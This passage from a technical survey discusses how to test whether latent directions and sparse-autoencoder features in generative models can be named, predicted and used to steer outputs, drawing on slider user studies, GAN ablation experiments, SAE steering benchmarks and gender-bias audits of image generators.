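| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 51% |
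| dSprites | Ground truth | 1.00 | 75% |
| Curves | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% |
| Curves | VAE | 0.40 | 63% |
| Curves | Ground truth | 1.00 | 83% |

The order is the same for both datasets and agrees with the disentanglement scores, but the VAE's differences from the other two models are only marginally significant.

The two VAEs have the same DCI score, but people found the dSprites VAE harder. On a scale from 1 to 7, its average difficulty was above 6, nearly as high as the autoencoder's, while the curve VAE's was 4.1, about the same as the ground truth's. Comments from the pilot study suggest that the difference came from what the sliders controlled. One slider in the curve VAE controlled the slope and another the height, but two sliders in the dSprites VAE moved the shape diagonally, which a participant found confusing. DCI gives a single score for the whole model, so it doesn't show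 which factors are mixed, and some mixtures may be much harder to work with than others.

### Why guessing one coordinate did not work

In their other task, Ross and colleagues asked participants to guess whether a hidden coordinate was low, medium or high. To help them, some participants had traversals, with seven images from each of five base codes, and others had *exemplars*, eight outputs for each level. With either kind of help, no difference between models was significant on any measure after correction for the number of tests. For dSprites, participants with exemplars were right 75% of the time for the ground truth and 61% for the autoencoder, the reverse of the order for the curves.

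Matching pictures by eye, which worked well for the autoencoder's curves, explains part of this. The test also treated each coordinate separately, although the effect of one may depend on another. In the curve formula, changing the frequency of a wave with almost no amplitude leaves a nearly straight line, and changing the amplitude of a very slow wave looks like a change of slope. Participants found such questions hard even though "frequency" and "amplitude" are accurate names. Accuracy was near 100% for simple properties such as size and slope, but close to the 33% expected from guessing for rotation and phase, which repeat after a full cycle.

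The layout of the traversals also mattered. Participants answered questions about a shape's vertical position almost perfectly, but struggled with its horizontal position, where the shape moved in the same direction as the row of images. The two factors are equally simple, so the difference must come from the display. Sliders avoid this problem because the image changes in place.

### Results on handwritten digits

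Handwritten digits have no list of true factors, so Ross and colleagues could not include a ground-truth model. They compared five learned ones, with 15 participants for each version. The semi-supervised β-TCVAE had learned from digit labels and gave users a set of buttons for choosing the digit. A question counted as completed at 75% agreement with the target:

| Model | Coordinates | Completed | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
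|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 38% | 5.6 |
| VAE | 5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| InfoGAN | 5 | 51% | 5.7 |
| β-TCVAE | 5 | 62% | 5.0 |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 5 | 73% | 3.4 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 35% | 5.3 |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 10 | 71% | 4.4 |

This supports the common belief that disentanglement methods help people, which researchers had mostly tested with automatic scores on synthetic images. The support is strongest for the semi-supervised model. Even there, the difference in completion from the five-coordinate autoencoder (p = 0.0006) is not significant at the corrected threshold of 0.00011, although the difference in accumulated error is. Choosing the right digit with one click probably also brings the image much closer to the target, whatever the other coordinates do.

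Ross and colleagues excluded participants who completed none of their seven questions, which makes the autoencoder look better than it was. The exclusions left 42% of participants for the autoencoder with ten coordinates and 88% for the semi-supervised model of the same size. If everyone excluded had completed nothing, the completion rates across all participants would be about 15% and 62%.

In a separate study, ten students thought aloud as they worked and could type a name next to each slider. For one coordinate of the semi-supervised model, students independently wrote "ccw" (counterclockwise), "LR Skew", "Rotation", "rotate" and "skew rotate cw/ccw", which describe a similar change. For another, they wrote "up", "Widthish", "paint white" and "rotate cw, change focus". Few could name anything in the autoencoder. One student had a feeling for what some of the β-TCVAE's sliders did but said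 there was "not an agreed upon word for it". A method that accepts only directions with a consistent name would discard such coordinates, even if people can use them.

Ross and colleagues argue that blindly moving sliders until the agreement score rises doesn't explain their results. If participants were searching blindly, models that can produce fewer different images should be easier, because there is less to search. But people did better with the semi-supervised model than with the plain β-TCVAE, even though it reconstructs digits more accurately, which suggests it can produce a wider range of images. Participants also improved most consistently over successive questions with the more interpretable models, as one would expect if they were learning what the sliders do. Eight of the ten students remarked, though, that the agreement score did not match their own sense of similarity.

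### Larger generators and more sliders

These models have at most ten coordinates and produce curves or small black-and-white images, whereas StyleGAN's W has 512 coordinates. *GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022) repeated the slider task with StyleGAN2 faces, without the agreement score. Each of 138 participants worked with between one and ten sliders, which controlled the leading GANSpace directions. Half of the tasks used plain sliders. The others used "filmstrips", which show five preview images along each slider and update them after every move, so each slider displays a traversal from the current face.

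Each additional slider raised the number of actions by an estimated 19%. It also made the final face less like the target, and participants rated the individual sliders as harder to interpret. Dang and colleagues recommend showing at most three to five sliders. Their design may exaggerate the effect of the number of sliders, because each added slider controls a lower-ranked component, which may be less meaningful in itself. Participants always went from fewer sliders to more, so their results with the larger sets could also reflect practice or tiredness.

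Filmstrips, which kept a traversal in view for every direction, reduced the number of actions and the random experimentation at the start of a task. But the study found no significant improvement in speed, accuracy or perceived interpretability. When asked how to improve the interface, 35% of those who answered wanted labels on the sliders.

*LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates directions separately for each neighbourhood of the latent space. Fifteen students reproduced six images of wild animals with this interface and six with GANSlider's filmstrips. Accuracy was similar, but LatentGandr took more time and more actions. Participants liked it for finding a starting point and preferred sliders for fine adjustments. They found both interfaces slightly opaque and again suggested labels. In LatentGandr, a label would be valid only within one neighbourhood, so users would need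 new labels after moving to another.

### Predicting the change before decoding it

Neither word overlap nor the slider task tests whether a name holds for codes that nobody looked at when choosing it. To test this directly, one could fix the name, draw new base codes, use the name to predict what a step in that direction will do at each, and only then decode to check the predictions.

The small decoder, which turns (z₁, z₂) into (z₁, z₂, z₁z₂), shows how such a test can detect an incomplete name. Someone who has seen traversals only at z₂ = 0 will name z₁ "brightness of the first pixel" and predict that a unit step in z₁ changes the output by (1, 0, 0). The actual change is (1, 0, z₂). Over codes from the prior, the squared length of the change averages 2 and the squared error of the prediction averages 1, so the name is right about the first pixel but misses half of the average squared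 change. A longer name, "brightens the first pixel, and the third in proportion to z₂", would let the person predict the whole change.

People can choose between possible outcomes even though they can't predict a photograph pixel by pixel. A participant would see the image from a new base code and the name "older", then pick which of two further images comes from a positive step. The wrong image could come from a step in the opposite direction, which would catch a name that describes the reverse of the actual change. In other trials, it could come from a different direction, scaled to change the image by the same amount so that participants can't just pick the more dramatic change. Participants should also be able to answer "no visible change", because that is what they should expect from an accurate name like "frequency" when the wave has no amplitude. Other participants would do the task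 with no name or with a name taken from another direction, to show how much people can guess from the images alone.

The number of base codes matters more than the number of participants. With two options and 100 base codes, someone guessing at random would get 60 or more right only about 3% of the time. Twenty people judging the same five codes would also give 100 answers, but they would test the name at only five points in the latent space. Steering benchmarks check whether an edit reaches its target, whereas in this test someone has to make a prediction before seeing the edit.

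A multimodal model could take the same test for hundreds of directions at much lower cost than human participants. It should be a different model from the one that proposed the names. A model that mistakes a turning wall for a change of colour when naming a direction may well make the same mistake when choosing the image, and the wrong name would pass.

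## Whether moving along a named direction controls the output

An accurate name lets people predict what a direction will do, but the direction may still be a poor editing tool. Suppose someone wants to make the person in a portrait smile. A "smile" direction controls smiling if it meets four conditions:

- The smile appears or grows.
- The rest of the picture, such as the person's age and the background, stays the same.
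- Strength has a predictable effect, so a larger step gives a broader smile and the user can choose a suitable step in advance.
- All this holds for other portraits too.

### What an intervention shows

Changing an activation and decoding the result tests whether that activation affects the output. Suppose a generator of street scenes has an internal unit that is active whenever the picture contains an umbrella. The unit may produce umbrellas, or it may respond to rain, since rain and umbrellas usually appear together. Observing the unit cannot show which is true. If a researcher switches the unit off while keeping the starting code the same, and the umbrella disappears, the unit must have helped to produce it, because nothing else differed between the two runs.

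This conclusion applies only to the network. If switching the unit on also makes the street wet, the generator links umbrellas to wet streets, which appear together in the photographs it learned from. They appear together because of rain, and opening a real umbrella does not wet the street.

### Switching units off and swapping them

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) ran such experiments on Progressive GANs trained on scenes. Each unit is a channel of a layer and produces a small map of activations across the image. They first looked for units whose maps match a kind of object. The score for a match is the area shared by the active region and the object, divided by the total area the two cover. One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables, although the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint. In the same layer, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or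 parts of tables.

Such a match is only a correlation, so Bau and colleagues tested for causation by forcing a set of units to zero (ablation) or to a fixed constant (insertion). The *average causal effect* on trees is the amount of tree in the images after insertion minus the amount after ablation. Objects usually depend on several units, so the researchers gave every unit a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusted the weights to maximize this effect, with a penalty for using too many units.

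In a generator of church images, ablating more of the tree units removed more of the trees and left the buildings in place. The same units worked for every image. This is fairly good control by all four standards, with the number of ablated units as a rough measure of strength.

The average causal effect combines the effects of inserting and ablating units, so it can hide a large difference between them. Suppose trees cover 10% of the original images, 40% after insertion and 9% after ablation. The effect is 31 percentage points, but 30 of those points come from insertion. The units can produce trees, but the generator produces nearly as many without them.

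Insertion also depends on the chosen constant, and the units may rarely take that value together. In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) instead use values from the model's own samples. They run two codes through the first layers of a generator, replace the first code's values in a group of channels with the second's, and run the remaining layers on the mixture. If the group encodes hair, the output should be the first face with the second face's hair. They choose the groups without labels, by clustering channels that affect similar parts of the image.

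They work inside the network because many useful properties, such as skin colour and hair colour, are correlated. The coordinates of a code are independent under the prior, so two correlated properties cannot each have their own coordinate. Internal channels can be correlated and still be changed separately.

Besserve and colleagues call a swap "faithful" if the original model could have generated the result, which differs from what the word means when applied to an explanation. They prove that a swap is faithful if the swapped channels and the others depend on separate parts of the code. In most generators, nearly every channel depends on the whole code, so the proof does not apply. The swapped values and the remaining values may then each be normal even though the model never produces them together.

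Unusual combinations can be useful for editing. Besserve and colleagues hope to place objects against backgrounds that never appeared with them in training. But such a picture no longer shows what the generator would do without the swap.

### Choosing a feature from a description

For diffusion transformers, researchers often edit with the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, trained 150 SAEs on SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, two transformers that can generate an image in a single step. The SAEs covered five layers of each model, three types of SAE and five ways of preparing the activations or starting the training. Each had 18,432 features, which is too many to name by hand, so the method finds a feature from a description such as "red dress":

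1. Generate 10,000 images. For each feature, find the 64 images in which it is most active and cut out the most active patch of each. Ignore features that are active in fewer than 64 images.
2. Convert the patches into embeddings with SigLIP 2, a network that compares images with text, and average them, giving more weight to stronger activations.
3. Convert the description into an embedding too, and pick the feature with the closest average.
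4. Add that feature's direction to the activations inside the region to be edited, here the dress, and generate the image again from the same prompt and noise.

The search for "red dress" may find a feature for dresses instead of one for red. A *contrastive* search avoids this by first subtracting the embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress", which leaves mostly the colour.

Xu and colleagues tested this by applying each of 100 changes to ten scenes, for a total of 1,000 edits. The changes concern colour, material, pattern, local appearance (straight hair to curly) and state or shape (a closed umbrella to an open one). In half of the scenes, the original prompt specifies a property that conflicts with the change, such as a green dress when the change is to another colour.

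The benchmark scores the target and its surroundings separately. The *target gain* is the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between the description and the edited region. The *outside change* is the LPIPS distance between the original and edited images outside that region.

For comparison, Xu and colleagues built a direction, which they call Oracle Dense, using information that the search does not have. In each case, they generated a second image from a prompt for the desired result, averaged each image's activations in the target region, and subtracted the original's average from the second image's. They also scored the images that the new prompt produced without any added direction.

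The table gives the target gain, with the outside change in brackets, for the best dictionary on each model under contrastive search. All values are multiplied by 1,000. SANA is the slower "teacher" of SANA-Sprint, and its edits use SANA-Sprint's dictionaries:

| Model | One retrieved feature | Oracle Dense | New prompt | Feature's share of the Oracle Dense gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 33.4 (166) | 38.8 (147) | 37.9 (393) | 86% |
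| Nitro-1-PixArt | 22.6 (54) | 29.0 (60) | 36.4 (290) | 78% |
| SANA | 30.0 (242) | 34.8 (219) | 39.3 (421) | 86% |

Averaged over all 15 dictionaries for each model, a single feature achieved 79%, 69% and 82% of the gain of Oracle Dense. It also changed the surroundings much less than a new prompt did. Colour and pattern were easier to change than state or shape.

Contrastive search had a higher average gain than direct search for every dictionary on every model. On SANA-Sprint, it raised the average gain across dictionaries from 21.8 to 30.6. But it did not reliably protect the surroundings, and on SANA the outside change increased for all 15 dictionaries. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because the search selects a feature by the patches that activate it, while the effect on the surroundings depends on what the feature's direction adds to the model.

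### What choosing the best strength does to the result

Xu and colleagues generated every edit at ten strengths, from 0.05 to 1.5 times the typical size of the activations. For each case and random seed, they kept the edit with the highest target gain. This raises the average gain compared with using one strength for everything. Suppose two cases gain 30 and 5 at a low strength, and 10 and 25 at a high one. Either strength alone gives an average of 17.5, but choosing the best for each case gives 27.5.

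Picking the best of ten strengths also makes chance variation look like a gain. If a direction had no effect on the score, and the ten scores varied independently around zero with a standard deviation of 5, the highest would still average about 7.7. The real inflation is probably smaller, because neighbouring strengths give similar images. Repeating the selection with a random direction would show how large it is.

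Oracle Dense went through the same selection, so the 86% ratio is more trustworthy than the gains themselves, but it could still be too high. For example, if the true gains were 20 and 30 and selection added 5 to each, the ratio would rise from 67% to 71%.

The 86% therefore measures how well one feature can work with the best of 15 dictionaries when someone tries ten strengths and keeps the best result. A person might edit a single picture this way, but the figure does not show that they could choose the right strength in advance. In one published example, raising the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 nearly doubled the outside change without improving the target gain.

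The figures for outside change may be too pessimistic, because the selection took the surroundings into account only to break ties, and a slightly weaker edit might have preserved them better. SigLIP 2 was also used to choose the feature and the strength and to score the result, so anything it consistently misses would affect all three stages.

In a smaller experiment in the same study, Xu and colleagues fixed the strength beforehand. For each of ten artistic styles, they chose one feature, used a few images to set a rule for counteracting it, and applied that rule to new images. A classifier then failed to recognise the style in 53.8% of SANA-Sprint's images and 44.0% of Nitro's. With the rule for a different style, the figures were only 3.5% and 1.2%, which match the classifier's error rates on unedited images, so the effect depended on using the right feature.

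The results varied considerably between styles. SANA-Sprint's rule for mosaics worked well and its rule for neon lines had little effect, while the reverse was true for Nitro. Xu and colleagues used these same results to choose the best dictionary for each model, so the averages may be somewhat too high.

### Good reconstruction with few usable features

Reconstruction accuracy can be a misleading basis for choosing an SAE. One SAE for an early layer of Nitro explained 99.97% of the variance in the activations but used only 1.5% of its features, roughly 280 of 18,432. Xu and colleagues sampled 184 of its features, and only one was active in enough images to meet their standard for visual evidence.

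A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can explain nearly all the variance in a model's activations and still miss a direction that controls the output. This can happen if the activations vary mostly along a few directions. Suppose there are two channels, with variances of 9,999 and 1. An SAE that reproduces only the first explains 99.99% of the variance, even if the second controls the colour of a dress.

Accurate reconstruction did not guarantee good steering either. Among the SANA-Sprint dictionaries used for contrastive editing, the one with the lowest gain (25.6) explained 96.7% of the variance, while the one with the highest gain (33.4) explained 94.6%. They differed more clearly in their number of searchable features, with 2,255 in the first and 15,754 in the second. They were also different types of SAE, so the number of features may not fully explain the difference in gain.

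Having more searchable features helps only up to a point. On each model, the three dictionaries with the fewest searchable features were the three weakest. Among the other twelve, those with more features tended to have lower gains on Nitro.

### Features that detect a concept without producing it

The method in *D-Scope* selects a feature by what activates it and then uses the feature to produce the same thing. In language models, a feature that is good at detecting a concept is often bad at producing it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, studied this with SAEs for two sizes of Gemma-2. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction most strongly promotes when applied straight to the model's output layer. They then calculated two scores:

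- The *input score* is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also on the list.
- The *output score* measures how probable the best-ranked token on the list becomes when the feature is amplified after the neutral phrase "In my experience,".

One feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. Amplifying it did not make the model write about anything primary. At high strength, the model kept repeating "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for hair in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When it was amplified to a suitable strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

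Few features scored highly on both measures. Features in the first half of the layers typically had high input scores, while those in the last third typically had high output scores. In the middle layers, both scores were usually low.

Discarding features with output scores below 0.9 raised the average number of listed tokens in a steered text from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. This test is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success both use the same list of tokens.

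*AxBench*, a separate benchmark for steering, gives a more independent result. These are the scores for two layers of the larger Gemma-2 model:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported by AxBench | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Prompting | 1.08 | 1.07 |

Arad and colleagues report that their feature selection improves SAE steering two- to threefold on this benchmark. That is roughly right compared with AxBench's own results, but their features scored higher than those results even before filtering. The filter itself raised the score by a factor of 1.9 in one layer and 1.2 in the other. Discarding a poor feature also removes its concept from the test unless another feature replaces it, so the remaining concepts may be easier. Prompting still scored about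 twice as high as the filtered features.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found, across several tasks and steering methods, that choosing the features most strongly associated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it.

Two features that detect the same things may change the output differently. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, show this for SAEs trained on DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. These networks analyse images rather than generate them, so a separate decoder has to turn their representations back into pictures. Two features had nearly the same top images and active regions, but changing one affected whether a pattern was present, while changing the other affected how dense it was.

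Gu and colleagues tested whether such edits help explain a feature by asking GPT-5.6-Terra, a multimodal model, which of two new images would activate the feature more. On bird photographs with DINOv3, the model was right 62.8% of the time from a text description and 73.0% from examples of high and low activation. Adding the edited images raised this to 74.8%. The edits helped in seven of eight settings, but never by more than 1.8 percentage points. A small gain is to be expected, because the model had to judge what activates a feature, and the examples already show that directly.

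In a test closer to control, Gu and colleagues changed a feature, decoded the picture, ran that picture through the network again, and checked whether the feature had moved in the intended direction. It had in 64.4% of cases for features of individual image patches, and in 87.0% for features of the network's summary of the whole image, which they changed through combinations of patch features. The failures could come from the SAE or from the separate decoder, so these percentages do not directly apply to a generator's own features.

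### When a gender direction also changes age

A "gender" direction that also makes faces older is poor for controlling gender alone, but it may still help explain the generator by revealing an association it learned from its training photographs.

*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) uses StyleGAN2 to create test images for face-analysis software. It fits a linear model for each attribute, makes the directions perpendicular (a correction also used in InterFaceGAN) and generates grids of faces, for example with five hair lengths crossed with five skin tones. In ordinary photographs, hair length and skin tone may be correlated, so it can be hard to tell which of them affects the software's errors. The grid removes this correlation by pairing every hair length with every skin tone. If the skin-tone direction also changed age, however, the comparison would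 again be confounded, this time by age.

Someone auditing the generator wants to know about the link between gender and age, but must first check that the method of finding the direction did not create it. Consider two simple generators:

- In generator A, z₁ sets how masculine a face looks and z₂ sets how old it looks.
- In generator B, z₁ again sets how masculine the face looks, but its apparent age is z₂ + 0.5z₁.

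Only B links masculinity and apparent age. Suppose a researcher looks for a gender direction in A with a small set of labelled faces, in which the men happen to be older. The men's average code is (1, 0.5) and the women's is (−1, −0.5), so the direction from women to men is (1, 0.5). Moving along it raises apparent age by 0.5 for each unit of masculinity. Moving along z₁ alone in B has the same effect, so the researcher cannot tell the two generators apart from the edited pictures.

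A researcher can tell A from B using unedited pictures. If the researcher draws both coordinates independently from a standard normal prior and generates faces from them, masculinity and age are uncorrelated in A but have a correlation of 0.45 in B.

Balancing the labelled faces by apparent age would not answer the question, because it removes the side effect in both generators. It gives the direction (1, 0) in A and (1, −0.5) in B, where the lower z₂ exactly cancels the ageing effect of z₁. The balanced direction in B is better for editing, but it hides the association that an audit is meant to find.

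Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025), in *SCALEX*, compare internal representations with unedited images in this way for professions in Stable Diffusion. They record the h-space activations for a neutral prompt, such as "a doctor", and for the same prompt with "female" or "male" added. The gender score is the neutral prompt's cosine distance from the female version minus its distance from the male version, so a positive score means that the default is closer to male. As a check, they generated images from the neutral prompts and used CLIP to classify the people as male or female. These are six of their ten professions, for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL:

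| Profession | Gender score, 1.5 | Images of women, 1.5 | Gender score, SDXL | Images of women, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | −0.0003 | 58% | 0.011 | 60% |
| Scientist | 0.009 | 42% | 0.017 | 33% |
| Chef | 0.014 | 12% | 0.019 | 3% |
| Doctor | 0.017 | 45% | 0.037 | 23% |
| Engineer | 0.039 | 2% | 0.043 | 7% |
| Pilot | 0.047 | 2% | 0.092 | 0% |

Professions with higher scores generally have fewer images of women, which is good evidence that the association affects what the models normally generate. Doctors are an exception, because they score higher than chefs in both models, yet more of the generated doctors are women. The score may partly reflect other differences between the prompts, such as age, clothing or photographic style.

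Zeng and colleagues deal with these differences by averaging over random seeds, which reduces the influence of traits that appear only occasionally. They treat traits that appear consistently as associations the model has learned. But a trait could also appear consistently because of the prompt's wording, so they tried five other ways of expressing gender in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The results correlated with the original scores at 0.92 for "woman" and "man", 0.84 for pronouns and 0.72 for titles such as "Ms." and "Mr.". First names correlated at 0.85, although names also suggest age and region.

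These checks do not rule out bias in the classifier. If CLIP tends to label anyone in a hard hat as male, it will undercount women among the construction workers. Having people label a sample of the images would reveal this bias. The h-space vectors come from a version of Stable Diffusion with an adaptor that predicts the finished image in one step, so they describe a slightly modified network.

The same vectors can edit images. Zeng and colleagues subtracted the vector for a portrait of a man from the one for a portrait of a woman and added the difference to the activations for a king, a farmer and a scientist. The published examples show female versions of all three. If such an edit also made the king look younger, the first step would be to check whether women look younger than men in the model's unedited portraits, according to people as well as a classifier. If they do, the edit has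 probably exposed a learned association. If they don't, the next step would be to add random shifts of the same size, to see whether almost any disturbance of h-space makes the king look younger.
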